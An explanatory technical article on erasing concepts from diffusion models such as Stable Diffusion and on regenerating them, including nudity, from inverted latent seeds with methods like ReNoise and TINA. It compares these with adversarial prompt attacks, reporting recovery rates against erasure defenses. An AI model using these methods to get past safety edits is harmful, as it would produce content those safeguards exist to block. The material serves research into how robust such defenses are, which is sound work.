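# Regenerating erased concepts from inverted latent seeds in diffusion models

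## What is a latent seed, and what does erasing a concept change?

Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt and an array of random noise into a picture. Developers train them on billions of captioned images from the internet, and the trained models can produce unwanted content, such as nudity or close imitations of a living artist's work. Filtering the data and retraining takes a lot of computation and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on filtered data for 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. The paper instead proposes concept erasure, which changes a finished model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style or person.

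An erased concept can reappear in a model's output. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took a set of church images and seven models that had been edited to stop drawing churches. For each image, they ran the model backwards to find an array of starting noise. When they ran the same model forwards from that noise, it redrew the church, and a classifier recognised a church in 96% of the new pictures. They concluded that the edited models do not forget. But they needed each picture to find its noise, so the noise may already have encoded the church and the model may only have decoded it.

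### From noise to image

The latent seed, $z_T$, is the noise from which generation starts, not the integer that programmers give a random number generator and also call a seed. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model used in most experiments on erasure, the latent seed is a 4 × 64 × 64 block of 16,384 numbers, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The finished picture has 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, or 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many. The seed is smaller because Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. An encoder compresses a picture into an image latent $z_0$ of the same shape as the seed, and a decoder expands such a latent back into pixels. All the steps between seed and image latent take place in this smaller space, which saves computing.

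Training starts from real pictures and spoils them on purpose. The procedure takes an image latent $z_0$, draws noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule, from nearly 1 at the first timestep to nearly 0 at the last one, $T$. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, the image latent has weight 0.95 and the noise 0.32, and the image is still clearly visible. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, the weights are 0.1 and 0.995, and the image is almost invisible. A neural network called a U-Net receives the mixture $z_t$, the timestep and a text condition $c$, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the mixture. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$.

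Generation goes the other way, from a seed with no picture in it. If the network's noise prediction is right, the mixing formula can be solved for the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(z_t - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big)$$

Early in the process this estimate is poor, so the sampler does not jump to it. It mixes the estimate with the predicted noise again, at the slightly lower noise level of the next step:

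$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

This is the DDIM sampling step, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (they write $\alpha_t$ for $\bar\alpha_t$). It belongs to a family of samplers that add fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$ at every step, and DDIM is the member with $\sigma_t = 0$. Nothing random happens after the draw of the seed. For fixed weights, each step is plain arithmetic on the output of the step before, so the whole chain is a function

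$$z_0 = G_\theta(z_T, c)$$

and one seed with one prompt always gives one image. Samplers that keep adding noise lack this property: the same seed leads to a different picture each time.

DDIM needs no retraining and can skip most of the timesteps, so it may need only 50 steps instead of 1,000. Song and colleagues also noticed that a given seed yields pictures with similar high-level features whether the sampler takes few steps or many, so the seed determines much of the picture. Because the chain contains no randomness, researchers can run it backwards, at least approximately, to recover a seed from an image.

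### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder, a neural network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors called embeddings. These enter the U-Net only through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, convert a text embedding $c_i$ into a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$. The layer compares the keys with features of the half-finished image to determine which words matter at each spot, then adds in the corresponding values.

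The model can also run on the empty prompt, written $\varnothing$. It then draws something or other, whatever the seed and the weights lead to. Developers train the network with and without text because they want the difference between the two predictions, which they exaggerate in order to make pictures follow prompts more closely:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

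This is classifier-free guidance. With $w = 1$ it returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values push the prediction further in the prompt's direction. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study that regenerates erased concepts without any text, used the common setting of $w = 7.5$ with 50 steps. When the prompt is empty, the bracket is zero and guidance has no effect, so the image depends only on the seed and the weights.

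### Which weights an eraser edits

Erasure replaces the weights $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$, which changes the image latent that a given seed leads to under a given prompt. Seeds still come from the standard normal distribution, and the image encoder and decoder stay the same. Methods differ in which weights they modify and, more importantly here, in which prompts they are designed to change the result for.

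**Fine-tuning away from a prompt.** Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It needs only the name of the concept. The goal is a model in which an image becomes less probable the more clearly the original model would label it with the concept $c$:

$$P_{\theta'}(x) \propto \frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

Translated into noise predictions, this gives the edited network a target to imitate:

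$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $w$. So when prompted with "church", the edited model should do what the original would do if guidance pushed it away from churches. In each of 1,000 training updates, the edited model partly denoises a latent under the prompt, and a frozen copy of the original predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. Those two predictions give the target, and the update moves the edited model's prediction towards it. The loss constrains the edited model only under the prompt $c$, not under the empty prompt.

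How far the effect spreads depends on which weights are tuned. ESD-x tunes the cross-attention layers. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles stayed largely intact. ESD-u tunes the rest of the U-Net, and it also removed Van Gogh's traits from images in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity and objects. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) does not follow this split and mainly uses ESD-x, on the grounds that it erases well and that ESD-u can badly degrade the remaining concepts.

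**Editing cross-attention in closed form.** Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat erasure as a least-squares problem. They want a new matrix $W$ that sends the embedding of each concept in an erase list $E$ to a harmless output $v_i^*$, while every concept in a preserve list $P$ keeps its old output:

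$$\min_W \sum_{i\in E}\|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

To erase an artist, they set $v_i^*$ to the old output for the word "art". The minimum has an exact formula:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i\in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Applying the UCE edit to $W_k$ and $W_v$ takes less than a minute. It works for up to about 100 artists at once, but image quality collapses at 500. The edit changes what the word "Van Gogh" contributes to the picture and leaves all the other weights, which handle the rest of image generation, unchanged.

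**Training against adversarial prompts.** Attackers soon found that altering a few tokens of a prompt could bring an erased concept back. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which trains against such prompts during erasure. It alternates between finding an altered prompt that makes the erased model's noise predictions match the unerased model's predictions for the true concept, and applying the ESD loss to that prompt. When used to erase nudity, a basic version of this training cut the success rate of a strong prompt attack from 73% to 43% but noticeably degraded ordinary images. The full method therefore adds a penalty for drifting from the original model on a set of unrelated prompts. It also edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net, which made the erasure more robust.

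That last choice matters for any seed-based test because an AdvUnlearn model of this kind keeps the original U-Net weights. With an empty prompt, only the embedding of the empty text can differ from before, so a test that bypasses the prompt is run on the unedited U-Net.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) works in two stages. The first uses adversarial training to search for ways of bringing the concept back. The second erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, using a harmless anchor concept to limit damage to everything else.

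Nine more methods appear often in work on erased models, and many are variations on these ideas. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tune the model towards a neighbouring concept, whereas ESD fine-tunes it away from the target. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) applies the closed-form edit repeatedly, *Receler* (2023) erases concepts through small added modules, and *Forget-Me-Not* (2024) acts on the model's attention. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describe two methods that use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

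| Method | How it erases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Fine-tunes until images for the target match those for an anchor: "Van Gogh painting" gives "paintings" | Kumari and colleagues |
| FMN | Redirects attention from the unwanted concept to others the model has learned, in as little as 30 seconds | *Forget-Me-Not* |
| SPM | Adds a one-dimensional adapter that transfers between models | *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* |
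| MACE | Trains one adapter per concept and fuses them in closed form, for up to 100 concepts | *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* |
| RECE | After a closed-form edit, derives a new embedding for the concept, edits that out too, and repeats | *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* |
| Receler | Trains small eraser modules in the cross-attention layers, with ESD's target and adversarial prompts | *Receler* |
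| SalUn | Uses gradients to find the weights most tied to the concept and fine-tunes mainly those | Zhang and colleagues |
| Scissorhands | General unlearning method that scrubs the influence of data by way of connection sensitivity | Rusanovsky and colleagues |
| EraseDiff | General unlearning method for removing the influence of data from diffusion models | Rusanovsky and colleagues |

### How researchers judge an erasure

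Researchers usually test erasure by prompting the model for the erased concept and checking whether it appears in the images. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one class of object erased. They generated 500 images per class from random seeds with the prompt "an image of a [class name]", then used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to identify the main object. Across the ten classes, erasure reduced the share of images in which ResNet-50 identified the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6%. For tench, a freshwater fish, the share fell from 78.4% to 9.6%.

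After ESD erased "church", the share of requests for a church that produced one fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. Church is therefore a weak test of regeneration, because the model lost little that a latent seed could bring back. Tench is a better test for models erased with ESD.

Even a perfect score on such a test rules out little. If 500 random seeds under one prompt produce no tench, then by the statistical rule of three, the share of seeds that would produce one under that prompt is probably below 0.6%. That is reassuring if the concern is ordinary users, but many particular seeds could still produce a tench, and the test doesn't cover the empty prompt. Rusanovsky and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which an erased model should have no seed that is both reasonably likely under the noise distribution and able to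 produce a good image of the concept.

The studies check that standard by comparing a regenerated image with the original in two ways. The recovery rate, which Xiang and colleagues call the attack success rate, is the percentage of regenerated images in which a classifier detects the erased concept. They use ResNet-50 for objects and, for Van Gogh, a classifier trained to distinguish 129 painting styles. Classifiers sometimes miss a concept, and even the unerased model scores only 78.4% for tench, so a recovery rate should usually be compared with the unerased model's score rather than with 100%.

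The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, compares the two images pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{pixel range}}{\text{root-mean-square error}}\right)$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and higher is better. At 34 dB, the typical error is about 2% of the pixel range, or 5 brightness levels out of 255. At 25 dB, the minimum Rusanovsky and colleagues set for a high-quality reconstruction, it is about 5.6%, or 14 levels. Each additional 6 dB halves the error. PSNR measures how closely the output matches the image of this particular church, whereas the recovery rate would also count a different church. Neither number depends on where the information came from.

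## How does inversion find the seed behind a given image?

Inversion runs the sampler backwards, from a finished picture of, say, a tench to a latent seed from which the same model, given the same prompt, regenerates the picture. The encoder first compresses the picture into an image latent $z_0$. The procedure then moves up one noise level at a time, through $z_1$, $z_2$ and so on, to the seed $z_T$. Each step uses the network's noise prediction, so inversion requires the model's weights.

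### Reversing one sampling step

A DDIM sampling step computes $z_{t-1}$ from $z_t$. Solving the same equation for $z_t$ gives

$$z_t = C_1\, z_{t-1} + C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

$$C_1=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}},\qquad C_2=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-C_1\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

The noise schedule fixes both coefficients, and $z_{t-1}$ is already known. But $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation. Computing it requires the network's noise prediction, which takes $z_t$ as input.

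Standard DDIM inversion gets around this by giving the network $z_{t-1}$ in place of $z_t$. Neighbouring latents differ little when the steps are small, so the two noise predictions should be close. In the version Xiang and colleagues describe, the network also receives the timestep $t-1$ instead of $t$.

A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose $\bar\alpha$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so that $C_1 \approx 0.943$ and $C_2 \approx 0.149$. Let the latent be a single number, $z_{t-1}=1$, and replace the U-Net with a toy network, $\epsilon(z)=0.5z$. The equation becomes

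$$z_t = 0.9428 + 0.0745\,z_t$$

and the exact answer is $0.9428/0.9255 \approx 1.0187$. The shortcut puts 1 into the right-hand side and gets 1.0173. Putting 1.0173 into the right-hand side gives 1.0186, and each further round shrinks the remaining error about thirteenfold. Nobody can solve the equation for a real U-Net by rearranging it, because its prediction is a complicated function of 16,384 numbers. Repeated substitution, however, needs only the ability to run the network.

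### How the errors build up

If the toy sampler starts from the shortcut's 1.0173, it returns 0.9986 instead of 1, an error of 0.14%. Over 50 steps with the same coefficients, the error would compound and the sampler would return 0.934. In a real model, the coefficients change from step to step and the errors may not all point in the same direction, but each step still starts from a latent that earlier steps have displaced.

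Inversion reconstructs an image more accurately when it takes more, smaller steps. In their DDIM paper, Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated test images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 18.5, 26.4 and 40 dB. The studies of erased models use 50 steps. At that number, plain DDIM inversion only just exceeds the 25 dB that Rusanovsky and colleagues require, and that result is for 32 × 32 pixel images and a model that takes no text input.

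Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) found in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* that the shortcut is least accurate in the first few inversion steps, close to the clean image, even when inversion uses 1,000 steps. An error in these early steps affects every later latent.

### Refining each step with ReNoise

*ReNoise* (Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) applies repeated substitution to real networks. At each noise level, it runs the U-Net on the shortcut's estimate of $z_t$, then repeats the step from $z_{t-1}$ with the new noise prediction to get a second estimate, and so on. The estimates do not approach the answer steadily, so the method averages several of them before moving up a level.

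The estimates settle down if

$$C_2\,\left\|\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z}\right\| < 1$$

near the solution. The norm measures how strongly a small change in the latent can change the network's prediction. For the toy network it is 0.5, and the product is the 0.0745 by which each round multiplied the error. No theorem guarantees that a trained U-Net meets the condition. Garibi and colleagues estimated the product for SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion v1.4, and found it below 1 throughout.

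In a test with a budget of 100 U-Net runs per image, refining each inversion step worked better than taking smaller steps. On 3,865 photographs, 50 plain inversion steps followed by 50 sampling steps averaged 26.0 dB. Twenty inversion steps with three refinements each, followed by 20 sampling steps, averaged 29.9 dB, which cuts the typical pixel error by about a third.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* mainly uses ReNoise for inversion. Rusanovsky and colleagues ran it on erased models with 50 inversion steps and five refinements per step, using each image's caption as the prompt. They chose five refinements because ten did worse. In their supplement, the PSNR of one reconstructed church image fell from 26.3 dB with five refinements to 16.9 dB with ten. An iteration that converges should not get worse with more rounds, so the convergence check on SDXL may not carry over to Stable Diffusion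 1.4 and its erased copies. A poor reconstruction can result from the inversion settings, so it is weak evidence that a model has lost a concept.

A method can reconstruct an image well without finding the seed that produced it. Zeng and colleagues could check this because they generated their test images from known seeds, using models trained on faces, bedrooms and churches. Methods based on repeated substitution rebuilt the images well but missed the original seeds. To measure how much this mattered, Zeng and colleagues blended each recovered seed with the true one and generated an image from the blend. If the two seeds had been nearly the same, the blend would have produced the same picture, but for these methods it often did not. Any seed that regenerates the erased concept is enough for a test of regeneration, but the difference between the recovered and original seeds matters when judging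 how typical the recovered seed is.

### Null-text inversion and the effect of guidance

Inversion gets harder when the sampler uses classifier-free guidance. At $w=7.5$, the guided prediction is

$$\tilde\epsilon = 7.5\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - 6.5\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

and the same factors multiply the errors in the two predictions. If those errors are equally large and unrelated, the combined error is about ten times the size of either. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, observed this in practice. For models without text, they describe the accumulated error of DDIM inversion as negligible. With strong guidance, the rebuilt images showed artefacts and the seeds could fall outside the normal distribution.

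Their remedy leaves the shortcut alone and corrects for it afterwards. They first invert the image with its caption and $w=1$, which turns guidance off, and store the whole series of latents $z_T^*, \dots, z_0^*$. Then they sample forwards from $z_T^*$ with $w=7.5$. At each step they adjust the embedding of the empty prompt, $\varnothing_t$, until the sampler lands as close as possible to the stored latent:

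$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\big\|z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\varnothing_t,c)\big\|^2$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the corrected sampler's current latent. The optimiser starts each embedding from the one it found at the previous step, while the weights and the caption's embedding stay fixed. Mokady and colleagues developed the method for editing photographs. For example, after inverting a picture of a baby on a sofa, a user can change "baby" to "robot" in the caption and keep the sofa.

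Null-text inversion has a drawback as a test of erasure because it returns a separate embedding for each of the 50 steps along with the seed. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, each embedding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the seed, and all 50 together have about three million. The optimiser can store much of the picture in these embeddings, so recovering an image this way does not show that a seed alone would have reproduced it. Rusanovsky and colleagues used the method only as a cross-check. On images of nudity, it gave between 27 and 30 dB, depending on the model, compared with about 34 dB for ReNoise.

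*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) avoids the optimisation by using the caption's own embedding in place of the empty one. The two terms in the guidance formula then cancel, so the guided prediction equals the plain prediction for the caption, and the sampler will follow the stored latents if the inversion ran without guidance. The terms also cancel when both prompts are empty, whatever the value of $w$, so inverting under the empty prompt avoids amplifying errors.

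### TINA's inversion without text

Erasers mostly change how a model responds to text, so Xiang and colleagues designed TINA to use an empty prompt, which keeps text out of the test. They had also found that plain DDIM inversion with a prompt such as "Van Gogh style" fails on erased models, which they attribute to the model counteracting the prompt.

That explanation is incomplete. Inversion and regeneration use the same edited network, so an exact inversion would compensate for the edit's effect on the prediction. Rusanovsky and colleagues did get close reconstructions from erased models when they used captions and ReNoise, a more accurate inversion method. The more likely cause is the shortcut, whose errors may grow faster in an edited network or under guidance.

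With the empty prompt, the shortcut restored the layout of a Van Gogh image but blurred the brushwork. Xiang and colleagues blame the missing text. They argue that without it, nothing constrains the predictions and the errors compound. This seems to conflict with the finding of Mokady and colleagues that inversion works well without text. The choice of images may explain the difference. Xiang and colleagues made their targets with the unerased model, using prompts and guidance, so an erased model would rarely generate such pictures from an empty prompt. This also means that the seed TINA looks for is different from the seed that originally produced the picture.

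To remove the shortcut's error, TINA treats each step as an optimisation problem. A correct $z_t$ satisfies the equation at the start of this section, so the method searches for the latent that violates it least:

$$\mathcal L_t(z_t) = \big\|\,C_1 z_{t-1} + C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - z_t\,\big\|^2$$

This is a fixed-point loss, which is zero exactly when putting $z_t$ into the right-hand side of the equation returns $z_t$. For the toy network, that happens at 1.0187.

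At each of the 50 noise levels, TINA computes the shortcut's estimate and then improves it with 25 updates of AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for a total of 1,250 updates per image. The learning rate is 0.001, and each update typically changes each number in the estimate by no more than about that amount, so the result stays within roughly 0.025 of the shortcut's estimate at that level. These small corrections add up over the 50 levels. Using too few updates produces distorted images. A tench reappeared in 70% of the images from a model that ESD had edited to remove it when TINA used all 25 updates per level.

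Experiments by Zeng and colleagues give some reason for caution about this procedure. They also tried gradient descent on single steps, minimising the distance between $z_{t-1}$ and the result of one sampling step from $z_t$. That distance is TINA's loss before squaring, up to the constant factor $C_1$. The method beat every other at the first step but gave highly inaccurate results at all later ones, for reasons they could not identify. They used different models, in pixel space, and TINA's starting estimates may prevent this failure. Still, it is safer to check for each image that the loss is low at every level than to assume it.

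### Why there is a seed to find

All these methods assume that a suitable seed exists. For an idealised sampler with infinitely small steps, it always does. Let $\bar z = z/\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ be the rescaled latent and $\sigma=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha)/\bar\alpha}$ the ratio of noise to image. In these terms, the DDIM step is simply

$$\bar z_{t-1} = \bar z_t + (\sigma_{t-1}-\sigma_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

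In the worked example, $\sigma$ rises from 1/3 to 1/2 during the inversion step. Song and colleagues pointed out in the DDIM paper that this is Euler's method, the simplest numerical way of following a differential equation, here

$$\frac{d\bar z}{d\sigma} = \epsilon_\theta(z,t,c)$$

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, a paper from the same months with a different Song as first author, arrived at an equivalent equation by another route. They describe the gradual addition of noise as a continuous random process, $dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$, in which $f$ and $g$ come from the noise schedule and $dw$ is the random part. Then they show that a process without any randomness has the same distribution of latents at every noise level:

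$$dx = \Big[f(x,t) - \tfrac12\, g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\Big]\,dt$$

This equation is called the probability flow. Its last term contains the gradient $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which points in the direction in which the density $p_t$ of noisy images rises fastest. The network's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ gives an estimate of this gradient, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x) \approx -\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Solving the equation forward in time turns any image into a seed, and solving it backward turns the seed back into the image.

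The map between image latents and seeds is one-to-one because of a standard theorem on differential equations. If the equation's right-hand side is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the latent changes the prediction by at most a fixed multiple of that change, then exactly one solution passes through each point. Solutions therefore can't cross or merge, so each image latent corresponds to exactly one seed and vice versa.

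This argument holds regardless of what the network has learned. The toy network meets the condition even though it was never trained on images. If $\bar\alpha$ ends at 0.01, its seed for any image latent is that latent multiplied by about 0.45. An image of a church has a seed in an erased model, in the unerased model and in a U-Net with random weights, if their predictions are smooth enough. The existence of a seed therefore cannot show that a model has retained the concept of a church. Xiang and colleagues encountered this problem in practice and added a constraint on the intermediate latents in a later version called TINA+.

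The network determines where the seed lies. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues call the encoding "uniquely identifiable", meaning that with enough data and perfect training, an image's seed depends only on the distribution of the training images. Two networks trained separately on that distribution would therefore give the image the same seed. Erasure changes the network's predictions, which changes the path from image to seed, so the church may end up at an ordinary seed or a very strange one.

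Real samplers take finite steps, which weakens the guarantee somewhat. Even in the toy example, the continuous equation maps 1 to 1.0182, whereas exactly inverting the DDIM step gives 1.0187. Inversion has to recover 1.0187, because the sampler that will redraw the image takes the same coarse steps. A finite step is certain to be one-to-one if $C_2$ times the Lipschitz constant is below 1, much the same condition as for ReNoise. With $C_2=0.149$, two different latents could lead to the same next one if the prediction changed more than 6.7 times as fast as its input. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the steps of real models are one-to-one.

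Proving that a solution exists takes weaker assumptions than proving that it is unique. If the network's output is continuous and bounded, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution $z_t$ for every $z_{t-1}$. The output of Stable Diffusion's U-Net is bounded because the network normalises its features just before the last layer. Each step therefore has at least one exact inverse, whatever the weights, but there may be several, and an algorithm may fail to find any of them.

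The encoder and decoder set a separate limit. The theorem concerns image latents, and most arrays of 786,432 pixel values cannot be decoded from any latent. Rusanovsky and colleagues use the mean of the encoder's output for a given picture as $z_0$. Even a perfect inversion of that latent reproduces only its decoded image, without the fine detail lost in compression. Erasure does not affect this loss, because erasers do not change the encoder or decoder. The loss matters most for finely detailed pictures, such as those with brickwork or brushstrokes, and Rusanovsky and colleagues measured lower PSNR for churches and Van Gogh images than for smoother subjects.

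## How well do erased models reproduce the concept from inverted seeds?

When the inversion is accurate, erased models rebuild pictures of the erased concept about as well as the unerased model does. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured this on 42 erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which cover nine erasure methods and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, church, garbage truck, parachute and tench. They did not test every method on every concept. For example, they tested UCE only on nudity and Van Gogh's style, and AC only on Van Gogh's style.

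### Erased and unerased models side by side

Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted each picture using ReNoise and the picture's caption, and did the same with the unerased model. The table shows the range across the erased models, taken from the paper's supplement.

| Concept | Erased models | PSNR, erased (dB) | PSNR, unerased (dB) | Recovery rate, erased | Recovery rate, unerased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
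| Church | 7 | 28.71–28.76 | 28.71 | 96% | 96% |
| Tench | 7 | 31.40–31.41 | 31.41 | 76–78% | 78% |
| Van Gogh | 6 | 27.17–27.60 | 27.61 | 88% | 88% |
| Parachute | 7 | 32.29–32.50 | 32.47 | 94–98% | 96% |
| Garbage truck | 7 | 28.93–29.01 | 28.97 | 80–86% | 82% |
| Nudity | 8 | 34.05–34.32 | 34.21 | 100% | 100% |

Except for nudity, every recovery rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 pictures per concept, each accounting for two percentage points.

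ESD models produced tench far more often from inverted seeds than in the usual prompt test. When Gandikota and colleagues prompted their ESD model for a tench, the classifier found one in 9.6% of images. From inverted seeds, the ESD model in this experiment reached 78%, the same as the unerased model. The contrast is smaller for church, because ESD had removed so few churches in the prompt test.

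Van Gogh is the only concept for which every erased model has a lower PSNR than the unerased model. AdvUnlearn has the largest gap, at 0.44 dB, or about 5% more pixel error. The classifier still found the style in 88% of each model's images, so the lower accuracy did not reduce the number of recoveries.

For tench, six of the seven erased models have the same PSNR as the unerased model to two decimal places, although their weights differ. This suggests a limit that all the models share, most likely the detail lost in the image encoder and decoder. If that loss makes up nearly all the error, PSNR mostly measures the encoder and decoder, and erasure can hardly affect it. One could check this by encoding and decoding each picture with no diffusion steps and comparing the PSNR.

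A less accurate inversion method does reveal differences between the models. Rusanovsky and colleagues repeated the nudity test with null-text inversion on four erased models. The unerased model scored 30.1 dB and had a recovery rate of 99%. Three of the erased models came within about 1.2 dB of that score and had recovery rates of 97% to 99%. The fourth, SalUn, scored 27.0 dB, which means its typical pixel error was about 43% larger than the unerased model's, and its recovery rate was 86%.

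With ReNoise, the SalUn model for nudity reached 34.05 dB and a recovery rate of 100%. Suitable seeds therefore existed, and null-text inversion was worse at finding them in this network. Its results with null-text inversion do not show that SalUn removed more than the other erasure methods.

### Two explanations for the equal scores

One explanation is that the erasers changed only how the model responds to the word "church" and left intact everything it needs to draw one. Rusanovsky and colleagues favour this view and conclude that the erased models retain the concept.

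The other is that the scores would look the same no matter what the erasers had removed. In principle, a church picture has a seed even in a network that never learned churches. If ReNoise comes close to finding it, a model that had truly lost the concept might also score 96%.

Both explanations predict the results in the table above, and testing more erasure methods or concepts would not distinguish between them. Rusanovsky and colleagues used the unerased model to show how a model that knows the concept scores, but they did not include a model known to lack it. Xiang and colleagues later ran such a control with a randomly initialised U-Net.

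Rusanovsky and colleagues have some evidence that inversion with ReNoise cannot rebuild every image. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result in a model with churches erased. The rebuilt picture had a PSNR of only 15 dB relative to the shuffled one, a typical error of about 18% of the pixel range.

Failure on the shuffled picture does not show that a model that had lost churches would fail on the original. The shuffled picture is full of hard edges and looks like nothing in the training data, while a picture of a church is an ordinary photograph in most respects, with sky, walls and perspective. A model that had lost churches but still handled photographs well might rebuild the original easily.

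The same experiment shows how much the choice of detector matters. With the rebuilt patches back in their original order, a classifier scored the picture about 0.0001 for "church", compared with 0.99 for the original. On CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, the rebuilt picture's similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's.

### Recovery rates with an empty prompt

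Xiang and colleagues tested TINA, their text-free inversion method, on models from twelve erasure methods. They tested eight of these methods for nudity, eight for Van Gogh and five for tench. They compared TINA with attacks that work through the text input, three of which (UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and CCE) apply to all three concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D alter a few tokens of the prompt, and CCE learns a new text embedding to represent the erased concept.

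The next table shows TINA's recovery rate beside that of the best text attack. A dash means that they did not test the combination.

| Erasure method | Van Gogh, best text attack | Van Gogh, TINA | Tench, best text attack | Tench, TINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32% | 70% | 46% | 70% |
| FMN | 56% | 72% | – | – |
| AC | 77% | 74% | – | – |
| MACE | 56% | 72% | – | – |
| SPM | 88% | 80% | – | – |
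| RECE | 64% | 74% | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 44% | 70% | – | – |
| EraseDiff | – | – | 34% | 68% |
| SalUn | – | – | 58% | 72% |
| Scissorhands | – | – | 6% | 78% |
| STEREO | 4% | 44% | 2% | 72% |

For nudity, TINA's rates ranged from 71% for SalUn to 98% for FMN, and no text attack beat it on any of the eight models. For Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk had higher rates than TINA against AC and SPM, although Xiang and colleagues write in their supplement that TINA has the highest rate against every defence.

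TINA outperforms text attacks most on the models that best resist prompts. On the STEREO model with tench erased, no text attack succeeded in more than 2% of cases, while TINA recovered tench in 72%. Defences against adversarial prompts evidently do little against seeds that TINA finds without text.

TINA and CCE, however, test different abilities. TINA computes a separate seed for each existing picture and succeeds if the model reproduces the concept in that picture. CCE learns a single embedding from 30 pictures of tench, which the model then has to use to generate 50 new images. TINA's higher rates therefore don't mean that an erased model draws tench more readily from noise than from prompts.

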